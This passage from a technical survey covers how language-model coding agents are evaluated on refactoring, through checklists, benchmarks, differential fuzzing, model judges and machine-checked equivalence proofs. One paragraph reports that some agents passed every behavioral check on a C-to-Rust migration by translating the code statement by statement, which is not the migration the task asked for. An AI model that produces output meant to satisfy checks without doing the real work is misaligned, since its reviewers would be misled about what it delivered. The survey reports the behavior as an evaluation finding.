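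*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) replaces the open-ended judgment with a checklist. Professional engineers wrote about 17 yes-or-no questions for each of 70 refactoring tasks, such as whether the agent removed the duplication or deleted the old functions and imports. A language model answers the questions. To succeed, an agent must also pass the old tests and any new ones, without editing the test files.

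If graded by tests alone, each model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed both checks on 48.6% of the tasks, the highest share of any model. Scores on a subset of the tasks rose with every Claude Opus release between August 2025 and April 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

A task from k6, a tool for testing how websites handle heavy traffic, shows how the checklist can catch problems that tests miss. The instructions were to replace two old methods with one new one and to delete the old `SetMain` method and its data fields. Claude Opus 4.7 did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code in place, which made the program longer. Its version also reran code on every call when it should have returned a saved result. A hidden test caught that bug, but ordinary tests would not have detected the leftover method.

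### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

A test that checks whether an agent restructured code can easily reject good work. It is too narrow if it fails correct solutions, for example because it calls a new helper function by a name that isn't in the task description. It is too broad if it checks for something the description doesn't require. Both faults make agents look worse than they are, while weak tests make them look better.

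*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 170 refactoring tasks in seven languages, selected from 29,782 candidates. The developers' solutions change 11.5 source files and 262 lines on average. In the largest task, from NASA's F' flight software, developers changed 244 files, including tests. The paper also cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified that found faulty tests in nearly 60% of the unsolved tasks it examined. Tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the examined tasks and too broad in 18.8%.

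SWE-Bench ProMax relies on tests for both checks. Each task comes from a commit in which developers changed the code and its tests together, and an agent has to pass the updated tests. These tests use the new structure, so code with the old structure should fail them. They can also be too narrow, depending on names or function signatures that only the developers knew. Experts therefore rewrote every task description to state what the tests require, and removed tests that enforced implementation details or checked unrelated behavior. However, removing narrow tests may also remove the ones that detect unfinished restructuring.

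GPT-5.2 had the best result, solving 41.2% of tasks in the agent program OpenHands. It solved only 21.8% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent, so the agent program can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 38.8%, and the open-weight model GLM-5 reached 36.5% at $0.24 per task, compared with $3.60 for GPT-5.2.

Most failures were unfinished refactorings. Shi and colleagues compared patches from two of the models with developers' patches. About 90% of the models' patches touched ten files or fewer, while the same share of the developers' patches touched about 20 or fewer. The agents usually changed the central files but missed other places that used the same code.

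Rules and detection tools can be too narrow as well. In SWE-Refactor, RefactoringMiner rejects a sensible alternative to the requested operation. CodeTaste used a language model to remove rules that enforced arbitrary choices such as exact names. A human expert agreed with about 80% of the model's decisions in a small sample, so some unfair rules probably remain.

### Broken behavior and unfinished changes

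Four of the benchmarks report the two checks separately:

| Benchmark | System | Kept behavior | Made the change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor | DeepSeek-V3 | 50% of tasks | 61% of tasks | 42% |
| CodeTaste, with instructions | GPT-5.2 | 76% of tasks | 89% of rules | 70% |
| SmellBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Qwen Code | 94% of tasks | judge's score of 0.50 | not reported |
| SWE Refactor Bench | all 520 runs | 23% of runs | 65% of runs | 17% |

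The most common failure depends on the task. On SmellBench, agents kept the program working but left much of the cleanup undone. On the other three benchmarks, they more often made the change but broke something. An agent asked to remove a smell from six files can stop after two, and the tests will still pass. Following a detailed specification or moving a whole project to a new language requires rewriting nearly everything, and each rewritten piece can introduce a fault.

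The 20 tasks in SWE Refactor Bench ask for migrations that preserve behavior but aren't meant to shrink the code, such as rewriting a C library in Rust or replacing a project's web framework. A language model checks that the old technology is gone. Two researchers independently judged 156 runs and agreed with the model on 140, and the model was stricter on most of the rest. A submission must pass every behavioral check for its task. The benchmark has 130,118 of these checks, with expected answers taken from the original programs.

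Hong and colleagues ran eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with several effort settings. In 252 of the 520 runs, the agent completed the migration but failed at least one behavioral check. In 30 runs it passed every check without a real migration, and in 150 it did neither. In the remaining 88 it did both, but only 28 of those runs held up when other agents searched for further differences. Claude Opus 5 did best, with five fully accepted migrations out of 20 and a score of 47.0 out of 100.

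In five of the 30 runs, the agent evaded the task of rewriting the C program cmark in Rust by translating the C code statement by statement. The results passed every check, but they kept the manual memory handling that the move to Rust was meant to eliminate, so the inspecting model rejected them.

Many of the broken migrations were nearly right. Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the behavioral checks, but only 26% passed them all. Across all 520 runs, 18 failed exactly one check. Some of these single faults would matter to users. In one web application, four models changed the home page's address in a way that breaks existing bookmarks. Hong and colleagues give no credit for a partial pass because an average pass rate hides such faults.

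Most tests also don't measure how fast the code runs. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) asked agents to restructure programs to run faster, and 19.3% of the submissions ran slower than the original. Across its 60 tasks, passing the functional tests had almost no correlation with getting faster. One rewritten image parser in C++ took about thirty times as long as the original. Ordinary refactoring tasks don't ask for speed, so the share of slower programs may be different there, but a benchmark that only compares outputs would not detect the slowdowns.

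## Running both versions on the same inputs, and asking a model to judge

Differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on thousands of generated inputs, finds faults that test suites miss. It works best on small functions that run on their own. To run code deep inside a project, researchers have models supply the values or calling code it needs. Others ask a model to read the change and judge whether behavior stayed the same, without running the code.

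### How a differential fuzzer works

A fuzzer produces random bytes, which rarely make a sensible input for a given program. Binary search, for example, looks up a number in a list, but its answer is meaningless unless the list is sorted. Someone has to work out which inputs are allowed and write a generator, a function that turns random bytes into allowed inputs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to do this.

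The model reads the original program and at least one example input, then writes the generator. For binary search, the generator builds sorted lists of distinct integers and picks the search target either from the list or at random, so that some searches succeed and others fail. DIFUZZI checks that the generator compiles, that it turns 100 random byte strings into inputs, and that the original program finishes normally on all of them. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and repairs the generator. DIFUZZI stops after three failed attempts.

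DIFUZZI then passes each generated input to both programs and compares the results. The fuzzer records which lines of either program an input runs and uses this to steer toward inputs that run different lines. It stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The tool reports inputs that caused a mismatch, so a developer can rerun them.

DIFUZZI hardly tests how a program rejects bad input. If the original program rejects a trial input with an error, DIFUZZI treats that input as invalid and has the model change the generator. In the experiments, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the original fail. The tool would therefore probably miss the loss of a check like the one that three debloaters deleted from `uniq`. It also counts two programs as agreeing when both fail, even if their errors differ.

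Dristi and Dwyer tried DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs from coding benchmarks. Half the pairs differed by one planted edit, and in the other half the second program was an independent solution to the same problem. DIFUZZI detected every planted edit that the benchmarks' own tests could detect, but only 92% of the differing independent solutions. A thousand generated inputs missed some differences that the benchmarks' tests had found, even though they covered 96% of branches in Python and 99% in Java.

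### Side effects, randomness and timing

DIFUZZI compares return values and printed output. If two functions return the same value but only one writes to a file, the tool treats them as equal. Each version also needs its own copy of the input, because side effects can change it. If the old version sorts a list in place and the new version then receives the same list, the sorted data may hide a fault that unsorted data would reveal.

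Programs that use random numbers or the current time give different results on two runs of the same version. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) removes details such as timestamps from the output before comparing it. It also runs every test a second time on both versions and discards the test if either result changes. This prevents many false alarms, but it also discards tests that fail only some of the time because a thread lock was removed. Without the lock that Blade deleted from `sort`, for example, a test might pass on one run and fail on the next.

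Neither tool compares running times, so a simplified function that takes thirty times as long can still count as equivalent, unless it exceeds a time limit.

### How often models break small programs

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) used an earlier version of the method to measure how often models break code. In that version, GPT-4 inferred the rules for allowed inputs and a person checked them. Six models each rewrote 364 Python solutions from three coding benchmarks, once to simplify them and once to make them faster, which gave 4,368 refactorings. The prompts included an instruction to return the code unchanged if the model could not improve it safely.

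Dristi and Dwyer ran each rewritten function on 2,000 generated inputs and each rewritten complete program on 1,000. Of the 3,538 refactorings that compiled and did not time out, 933 (26%) gave a different result from the original on at least one input. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. It was 22% on HumanEval, a set of short functions, and 32% on APPS, a set of complete programs.

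On average, simplifying programs broke them as often as optimizing them did, about 26% of the time. This is surprising, since simplifying usually takes smaller edits. But the models differed. GPT-4o broke fewer programs when simplifying on all three benchmarks, for instance 9% on HumanEval against 20% when optimizing. Olmo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, broke more when simplifying, with 44% against 28% on APPS.

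Of the 933 broken refactorings, 202 passed all the tests that came with the benchmark. Liang and colleagues warn against reading this 22% as a failure rate, because it is a share of the broken refactorings only. A reviewer who has just seen the tests pass needs a different figure, the share of broken refactorings among those that passed. The other 2,605 refactorings matched the original on every generated input. If they all pass their tests too, then 2,807 pass in total, and

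$$\frac{202}{2{,}807} \approx 7\%$$

of them are broken, or about one in fourteen. The true share is higher if the tests rejected some sound refactorings or if the fuzzer missed some faults.

Having more tests did not visibly help. MBPP, the third benchmark, has three tests per problem and APPS has about 21, yet the tests in both missed about 22% of the broken refactorings. The programs in APPS are longer, so they may need more tests.

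Liang and colleagues also point out that the 3,538 refactorings are a filtered set, with 830 of the original 4,368 attempts dropped. The failure rate across all 4,368 was 21% if none of the dropped attempts were failures and 40% if all of them were. Most of those failures would be easy to notice, since code that does not compile cannot reach users.

All six models are now old, and current ones would almost certainly break fewer programs of this size. The closest evidence for newer models is SWE Refactor Bench, where 60 of the 88 migrations that passed every behavioral check failed the further search for differences, a much larger share than one in fourteen. However, moving a whole project to a new language or framework leaves far more room for error than simplifying one function, so the rate for an ordinary cleanup by a current model is probably much lower than 60 in 88.

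### What a run without a mismatch shows

Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn input reveals a difference between two versions. The chance that $n$ independent inputs reveal none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest mismatch rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 2,000 inputs the bound is 0.15%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. A function that receives a million calls a day could therefore pass the 2,000-input check and still give up to 1,500 wrong results a day. The check usually misses rare faults. If one input in 10,000 reveals a fault, 2,000 inputs have an 18% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 inputs.

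The bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. If a generator never makes empty lists, the bound for the simplified averaging function approaches zero as the run continues, even if a program that uses the function passes it an empty list every day and crashes each time. Replaying inputs recorded during real use would bring the bound closer to what users experience, although future inputs may differ.

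The formula also assumes independent draws, but a coverage-guided fuzzer chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones reached. This usually finds rare branches faster than random drawing, but it means the 0.15% is a guide to the strength of a clean run, not a guarantee.

### Code that cannot run alone

DIFUZZI needs programs that contain everything they use. Most code in a real project depends on objects, settings and services that other parts of the project create. A small change to Scrapy, a Python framework for crawling websites, shows how a fault can hide there. Scrapy's developers simplified the code that decides how often to retry a failed request. With shorter names, the change was:

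```python
# before
limit = self.default_limit
if 'limit' in request.meta:
    limit = request.meta['limit']

# after
limit = request.meta.get('limit') or self.default_limit
```

If a request sets its retry limit to 0, the old code uses 0. The new code falls back to the default and retries, because Python treats 0 as false in an `or`. The developers noticed and fixed this several days later.

*ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) runs the old and new versions of a function without the rest of the project. When the code reads a missing value, a small model predicts what kind of value it should be, such as an integer, a list or an object, and ChangeGuard picks a random value of that kind. The integers it can pick include −1, 0, 1 and any that appear in the function. It can also pick strings from the function, so a branch that runs only if a variable equals "new" may run. For an object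 of unknown type, it supplies a stand-in that accepts almost any operation.

The tool gives each version its own copy of the same values and repeats the run up to 300 times with new random choices. It compares return values, changes to the arguments, printed output and errors. It also logs every call to a missing outside function, with its arguments, and compares the two logs. This partly handles side effects. For example, the tool doesn't write files, but it can detect that only one version tried to write one.

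Gröninger and colleagues tested ChangeGuard on 224 hand-labeled commits (saved changes) from ten Python projects. It flagged 91 of the 131 commits that changed behavior, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 93 that did not. Some of the false alarms may come from invented values that the real program would never pass. The projects' own tests detected only 10 of the 131 changes, mostly because they were inconclusive on 165 of the 224 commits. Many of the 131 changes were probably deliberate, so these results don't show how often tests catch accidental ones.

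The labels also show that commit messages are an unreliable guide to whether a commit preserves behavior. The researchers started with 149 commits whose messages contained "refactor", "simplify", "cleanup" or "optimize". Even if all 93 commits that preserved behavior came from this group, the other 56 either changed behavior or left the researchers unsure.

*SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write tests that run on both versions of a Java program. Tests written for the old version often don't compile against the new one, for example because the refactoring renamed a method. The model therefore first writes a new class that reaches the changed code through public methods and compiles against both versions. It then writes tests for that class and for any unchanged code in the project that calls the changed part. If a test gives different results on the two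 versions, SemaDiff reports a behavior change.

In one of their examples, developers shortened the method `getTokenList` in an Apache library to a single line. The old version copied an array into a new list and returned the list, while the new version wraps the array directly. The returned list has the same contents but can no longer grow, so a program that adds an item to it now crashes. The list also shares its storage with the library, so changing an entry changes the library's own data. A test that only reads the list would still pass.

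Ayub and colleagues collected 183 commits that contained refactoring and labeled them by hand. SemaDiff never flagged a commit that preserved behavior, but it found only 53 of the 95 that changed it. Part of the gap comes from the definition. The researchers counted any added functionality as a behavior change, such as making a private method public, and a test that must compile against both versions cannot call a method that is public in only one. They also asked GPT-5 for a verdict on each commit without running anything, and it found more changes at the cost of false alarms:

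| Method | Commits | Behavior changes found | Harmless commits flagged | Wrong among "no change" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects' own tests | 224, Python | 10 of 131 | 2 of 93 | 29 of 47 |
| ChangeGuard | 224, Python | 91 of 131 | 27 of 93 | 12 of 60 |
| SemaDiff | 183, Java | 53 of 95 | 0 of 88 | 37 of 123 |
| GPT-5 reading the commit | 183, Java | 87 of 95 | 16 of 88 | 8 of 80 |

The last column depends heavily on the mix of commits. More than half of the commits in each set changed behavior, so a "no change" verdict would be wrong less often if most commits were harmless cleanups. The two halves of the table also cover different languages and projects, so they do not show whether ChangeGuard is better than SemaDiff.

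SemaDiff's results depended on the class the model wrote. Tests aimed at that class exposed over 98% of the changes SemaDiff found, while tests aimed at the projects' existing callers exposed about 15%. In half the cases, nothing in the project called the changed code, which is normal for a library.

Hu and colleagues found the same bottleneck in Python. For a changed private function, DiffTestGen follows calls backward until it reaches functions that users can call, and gives the model up to five of the shortest routes. The model writes tests, and the tool then shows it which changed lines the tests have not run. DiffTestGen exposed a behavioral difference in 350 of 439 pull requests from four large projects. A simpler tool without the routes exposed one in 277, though it wrote more than four times as many tests. DiffTestGen takes about 16 minutes and costs about four cents per pull request.

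### Models as judges of a change

GPT-5's result in the table raises the question of whether running the code is necessary. Gheyi and colleagues tested models as judges on 226 known bugs in Java refactoring tools. Each case is a program of at most 28 lines, shown before and after a faulty refactoring. The model must decide whether the new version fails to compile, behaves differently or is correct. If it reports a behavior change, it must also supply a test that compiles against both versions and gives different results.

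Both of the main models solved the following case in all five attempts. Class C inherits from class B, which inherits from class A. A method in B calls `super.k()`, which runs A's version of `k` and returns 10. Eclipse, a Java editor, moved the method down into C. There, `super.k()` runs B's version of `k`, which returns 20, so the program prints a different number without any error.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 225 of the 226 cases correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 214 and GPT-5.4 judged 212. These figures overstate how useful the models are as judges, because 185 of the cases are compilation errors, which a compiler would catch anyway. In one of them, GPT-5.4 wrongly declared the code valid in all five attempts. Of the 41 real behavior changes, Gemini caught 40 and the other two models caught 38 each. With so few cases, catching 38 of 41 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from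 81% to 97%. When Gheyi and colleagues set GPT-5.4's randomness to zero, it caught only 24. The bug reports have been public for years, some since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training.

All 226 refactorings are faulty, so a judge that always answered "faulty" would catch them all. To measure false alarms, the researchers added 50 correct refactorings of small generated programs. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected two of these, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open-weight model, rejected seven. GPT-5.4 also judged 44 refactorings of real projects from the diff alone (the changed lines with a little context) and was allowed to answer "unknown". It did so 18 times, usually because the answer depended on code outside the diff.

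*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) reports a test that used only diffs, taken from 217 refactorings that Rope, a Python refactoring tool, made to TextBlob, a language-processing library. A developer with ten years of experience labeled 64 of the refactorings as changing behavior. GPT-OSS-20B, taking the majority answer of three runs, flagged 91% of those 64, and 67% of all the refactorings it flagged were among them. That works out to about 58 found, 6 missed and 29 false alarms.

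One of the bugs concerns the kind of method that a cleanup would target. TextBlob stores text in a special list:

```python
class WordList(list):
    def append(self, obj):
        ...    # turns plain text into a Word, then stores it

    def extend(self, items):
        for item in items:
            self.append(item)
```

Rope removed the `extend` method, which looks redundant because Python's lists already have one, as part of an Inline Method refactoring. Calls to `extend` now go to Python's built-in version, which skips the conversion, so the list ends up holding plain text and the program runs without an error. Oliveira and colleagues reported 13 distinct bugs to Rope's developers, who accepted 12.

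The judge's errors depended on what each model treated as behavior. Given the same diffs, GPT-5.2 Thinking caught all 64 refactorings that the expert had labeled as behavior changes, but it flagged 197 of the 217 refactorings in total, and 133 of those flags contradicted the expert's label. In one disputed case, Rope deleted the public method `upper` from the list class, and the diff showed no remaining calls to it. The expert considered this harmless, but GPT-5.2 flagged it because programs outside the project might call the method and would now fail. That reasoning is sound, but whether the deletion is a real fault depends on who uses the library.

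A judge can also miss errors that running the code once would reveal. In another of Rope's refactorings, a class used a function that the file defined only further down, so the file crashed on loading, but GPT-OSS-20B approved the refactoring.

How useful such a judge is depends on how rare faults are among the changes it sees. Suppose 1,000 refactorings have passed their tests but 7% are broken, as in the February study's calculation. A judge with GPT-OSS-20B's error rates on the Rope diffs would flag about 63 of the 70 broken ones and about 176 of the 930 sound ones, so roughly three in four of its warnings would be false. With GPT-5.4's rates on the small Java programs, it would flag about 65 broken and 37 sound ones. These estimates are optimistic, because faults that tests miss are probably harder than average for a judge to catch too.

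Dristi and Dwyer compared language-model judges directly with the fuzzer DIFUZZI. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, like the fuzzer, detected every planted single edit. On the independently written programs, the fuzzer detected 92% of the pairs that differed, Kimi 82%, Gemini 75% and Qwen 2.5 Coder 51%. The models also had to name inputs that would reveal the difference. Kimi's inputs did so 86% of the time and Qwen's 11%, whereas DIFUZZI reports an input only after running it has revealed a difference.

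### Tests that follow the size of the edit

A model can also write tests for the new version, and agents often do this after changing code. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) examined how code changes affect such tests, using eight models and 22,374 variants of Java and Python programs. Some variants contained an edit that changes behavior, such as a loop that stops one step early, and others contained an edit that preserves it, such as a renamed variable or an empty `else` branch. For each variant, a model wrote new tests without seeing the original program.

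The edits that changed behavior touched one line on average, and the harmless ones touched 2.4. The models' tests changed more after the harmless edits, when only 18% matched a test from the original suite, compared with 29% after edits that changed behavior. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to how much of the text has changed than to what the change does. But two tests match if they run the same lines, so edits that insert lines may lower the match rate by themselves.

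The tests' expected results were also unreliable. The researchers kept only original programs that passed all their tests. On average, 79% of the tests still passed after a harmless edit, and 67% after an edit that changed behavior. A failing test is therefore only weak evidence that an edit broke something.

More than 99% of the tests that failed after a behavior-changing edit passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the models remembering the original programs from training. A simpler explanation for some cases may be that the model wrote the test for what the code was evidently meant to do, since a loop that skips its last item, for example, looks like a mistake. Such a test is useful for checking a cleanup because it fails on the broken version.

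The remedy is to take the expected answer from the original program. If a test consistently passes there and fails on the simplified version, behavior has changed. If it fails on both, the model's expected answer was wrong. SemaDiff and DiffTestGen both run their tests on the original version for this reason. An agent that writes tests only after simplifying the code, and runs them only on its own version, cannot make this comparison.

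### Whether anyone wanted the difference

Running two versions on the same inputs can show that they behave differently, but not whether the developers wanted the difference. The pull request description often states what they intended, and a model can read it. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests to find differences, then has a model compare each one with the developers' stated intention. The tool found 19 real problems in open-source projects. Each pull request took about 12 minutes of computing time and cost about $0.003 in model fees.

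Hu and colleagues ran the same model-based check on the differences that only DiffTestGen had exposed, which came from 70 pull requests. The model classified the differences in 63 of them as intended and flagged seven. The researchers inspected only those seven and confirmed five as real bugs, two of which the developers had already found and fixed. The number of bugs among the other 63 is therefore unknown.

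The model has less to judge in a pure refactoring, because any difference in behavior is suspect. Its judgment matters more when a pull request combines a cleanup with a bug fix, or when debloating removes a feature on purpose. In debloating, the model also needs the list of kept features to tell expected differences from faults.

A judge also helps when the developer can't run the code, for instance because it controls hardware they don't have, or when a change might break callers outside the project, as with TextBlob's `upper`. In these cases, its opinion is the only quick evidence available, but the 18 "unknown" answers on real diffs suggest that it will often need more context than the diff contains.

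When the code can be run, a model judge is most useful for proposing an input on which the two versions might differ, because running both on that input shows whether they do. If the judge concludes that nothing has changed, no single run can confirm it. Confirming it for every input takes a machine-checkable proof.

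## Machine-checked proofs that two programs behave alike

The proof for the averaging function needed only two cases because both versions use Python's `sum` instead of their own loops. A loop can take any number of steps, so a proof can't go through them one by one. It has to define how the variables of the two programs relate and show that every step preserves that relation.

### Proving a simplified loop

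The original loop below adds up the starting positions of `n` items that each take four bytes. The simplified version drops the variable `offset`.

```python
# original
i = 0
offset = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + offset
    offset = offset + 4
    i = i + 1

# simplified
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + 4 * i
    i = i + 1
```

Write $i_1$ for the value of `i` in the original, $i_2$ for its value in the simplified version, and so on. The relation is

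$$i_1 = i_2,\qquad n_1 = n_2,\qquad \mathit{total}_1 = \mathit{total}_2,\qquad \mathit{offset}_1 = 4\,i_1$$

It holds when the loops begin, because `n` is the same input and everything else is 0.

Now suppose the relation holds before an iteration. Because `i` and `n` are equal in both programs, either both loops continue or both stop. If they continue, the original's new total is $\mathit{total}_1 + \mathit{offset}_1$, which by the relation equals $\mathit{total}_2 + 4\,i_2$, the simplified version's new total. The new offset is $4\,i_1 + 4 = 4(i_1 + 1)$, four times the new `i`, so the relation still holds after the iteration.

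The relation still holds when the loops stop, and it includes $\mathit{total}_1 = \mathit{total}_2$, so the two programs compute the same total for every `n`. They also run the same number of iterations, so one can't finish while the other runs forever.

Computer scientists call such a relation a loop invariant, and finding it is usually the hard part. Without the equation for `offset`, the proof would fail at the step for `total`.

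Tony Hoare published a logic in 1969 for proving statements about a single program, of the form "if this condition holds before the code runs, that one holds afterwards". Nick Benton extended the idea to pairs of programs in 2004, in what is now called relational Hoare logic. Its statements look like this:

$$C \sim D : \Phi \Rightarrow \Phi'$$

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, call such a statement valid if, whenever the starting states of fragments $C$ and $D$ satisfy $\Phi$, the fragments either both run forever or both finish in states that satisfy $\Phi'$. For two whole programs, $\Phi$ is usually "the inputs are equal" and $\Phi'$ is "the results are equal".

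The logic also has rules for joining statements. When each program has two parts, one can prove one statement about the first parts and another about the second, then join them if the condition that holds after the first parts implies the condition the second parts need. The rule for loops works like the argument above. If one iteration preserves the invariant and the loop conditions always agree when it holds, the whole loops preserve it too.

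The starting condition $\Phi$ can also restrict the inputs to the set $K$ that a user cares about, which makes the method suitable for debloating. When LMCAS trimmed `wc` for a user who only runs `wc -l`, it left a loop that just counts lines. The proof that this loop is equivalent to the original uses a $\Phi$ in which the original's `count_chars` is 0 and its `count_lines` is 1. Nothing in the original loop changes either value, so the original, like the trimmed version, never decodes characters and always adds one to the line count. The proof covers every file the user might count, provided both programs read the same lines from it.

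### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

Each check in such a proof is a statement of arithmetic and logic, and programs called SMT solvers can settle many of these automatically. A solver looks for a counterexample, which for the loop above means values of `i`, `n`, `total` and `offset` that satisfy the relation before an iteration and violate it afterwards. If it establishes that none exist, the step is proved. If it finds some, the programmer can see what went wrong. The solver may also run out of time without an answer.

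Compiler developers use solvers to check the many small rewrites that compilers make to speed up programs. If a compiler replaced `x * 2 / 2` with `x` for an unsigned 32-bit number, the solver would find a counterexample. When `x` is 2,147,483,648, doubling it overflows to 0, and half of 0 is 0. The solver represents the number as 32 bits and reasons about them symbolically, so it doesn't have to try all four billion values. In Python, integers have no size limit, so rewriting `x * 2 // 2` as `x` is correct.

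Checking the result of each compilation in this way is called translation validation. Alive2, for example, validates optimizations in LLVM, a toolkit that many C, C++ and Rust compilers rely on. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once and for all, as researchers did for CompCert, a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the landmarks of the field. CompCert's correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

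Loops limit what a solver can do without help. Alive2 handles a loop by unrolling it, which means writing out its body a fixed number of times and checking only that many iterations. If a program saves its buffer to disk after every 100 entries and a cleanup deletes the save, a checker that unrolls the loop eight times will find no difference. A proof can cover any number of iterations by using an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through the loop, but someone has to supply it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often requires users to write invariants and similar annotations, which takes a kind of logic most developers have never learned.

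Memory causes trouble because two names can refer to the same data:

```python
a[0] = 1
b[0] = 2
return a[0]
```

Simplifying this to return 1 is correct unless `a` and `b` are the same list, in which case the original returns 2. The proof has to cover every way the program's references could overlap, or state which references never overlap.

Calls to outside code raise a similar problem. If the solver doesn't have the code for a function `f`, it can treat `f` as an unknown operation that always returns the same result for the same argument. Under that assumption, `f(x) + f(x)` equals `2 * f(x)`. But if `f` reads the next number from a file, the two can differ, and the simplified program also leaves one number unread. A sound proof needs either a description of what `f` does or a check that both programs make the same calls in the same order.

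### A right verdict from a faulty argument

Language models might supply the invariants that solvers lack. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the models don't have to be reliable, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

An argument in plain English has no such safeguard. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes one row of a picture of the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel, the program starts `x` and `y` at 0, applies a formula to them repeatedly, and counts the steps until the result grows too large or the program reaches a step limit. The optimized version saves multiplications by storing squares and using $(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2 = 2xy$. It also resets `x` and `y` at a different moment. Leaving out most of the details, the two programs are:

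```python
# original
x, y = 0, 0
while px < width:
    ...                  # apply the formula to x and y
    px = px + 1
    if px < width:
        x, y = 0, 0

# optimized
x, y, first = 0, 0, 1
while px < width:
    if first == 0:
        x, y = 0, 0
    ...                  # apply the faster formula
    px = px + 1
    first = 0
```

The programs are equivalent. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 for a verdict three times each, and all six answers were correct. But one of Opus's explanations includes the false claim that `x` and `y` each have the same value in both programs at the top of the outer loop. In a run that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, `x` reaches 5 on the first pixel. The original program resets it to 0 before returning to the top of the loop, while the optimized program returns there with `x` still at 5. Sol's explanation doesn't include the false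 claim, but it omits how the two programs relate at that point, and its argument depends on that relationship.

The correct invariant has three cases. Before the first pixel, `x` and `y` are 0 in both programs. Between pixels, they are 0 in the original but can have any value in the optimized program, which hasn't reset them yet. After the last pixel, neither program resets them, so their values match. This last case matters because the final values of all variables count as output in this study.

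Opus's mistake was harmless here, but someone using the same argument would miss a real bug. If the optimized program used `x` before resetting it, the two programs could give different results, and a reader who accepted Opus's claim would wrongly conclude that they were equal. Opus also had to write the argument as a formal derivation, in which every claim names the code it applies to. In its first attempt, it assumed the relation between the outer loops, which cover 80% of the statements, without proving it. It then found the three-case invariant and completed the derivation in 87 steps. Sol's first derivation passed every check.

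### Two hundred equivalent pairs

Wang and colleagues tested five models on 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two small languages. The median pair has 42 statements across its two programs. Both languages have only whole numbers, assignments, conditions and loops. One language replaces familiar symbols with strange ones, such as a square for addition. The other also reverses conditions, so a loop runs while its condition is false. These changes make it harder for a model to rely on habits from Python or C.

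A model may state a claim about a fragment as an explicit assumption instead of proving it. The solver cvc5 then checks the assumption and the links between claims. The researchers accept a proof only if every step, link and assumption passes. With feedback on which parts failed, the model can revise the proof up to twice.

| Model | Correct verdict in plain English | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted after feedback | Share of the code left to the solver at first |
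|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% | 94% |

The last column covers accepted proofs only. Overall, acceptance rose from 56.4% to 80%. Part of the gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Of the 303 failed proofs that the models repaired, 126 had failed at first because the checker could not read them. Judging from the published counts, about 70 other proofs passed at first but failed in the end. The feedback procedure has the model replace its assumptions with its own proofs, and a faulty replacement can invalidate a proof that had passed.

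The verdicts in the table are weak evidence of understanding because every pair in the benchmark is equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would score 100%. The results don't show how well these models would reject a simplification that breaks a program.

Models also get credit for proofs that leave the work to the solver. The researchers kept only pairs that cvc5 had already found equivalent, so a model could pass by assuming the entire claim. Among accepted first attempts, 38 of Luna's 81 and 50 of Qwen's 80 proved nothing about any statement themselves. Sol and Luna both ended up with accepted proofs on 146 tasks, but 93 of Sol's proofs contained no assumptions, compared with two of Luna's.

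Whether a model proves a step or assumes it matters most for loops. The solver checks an assumed loop only for a limited number of iterations and with fixed-size numbers, although numbers in the two languages have no size limit. Luna and Qwen proved a loop in only about 17% of their accepted first attempts, against 77% for Sol. Their remaining accepted proofs show that the programs agree up to a bound, which is strong evidence but not a proof for every input.

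Wang and colleagues also gave the models single claims from their own proofs and asked whether each was true. The models agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time, but most of the claims were true. Of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, the models accepted 27 (6.6%). One false step invalidates a proof, so a checker is still needed even when a model approves every step.

A proof can also fail because its claims, though true, don't fit together. The solver confirmed every assumption in 161 of Luna's first attempts, but 23 of these proofs contained a faulty link, usually because what Luna had established about one piece of code was not enough for the next. A reviewer who reads a simplification function by function can make the same mistake.

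### When the code already has a proof

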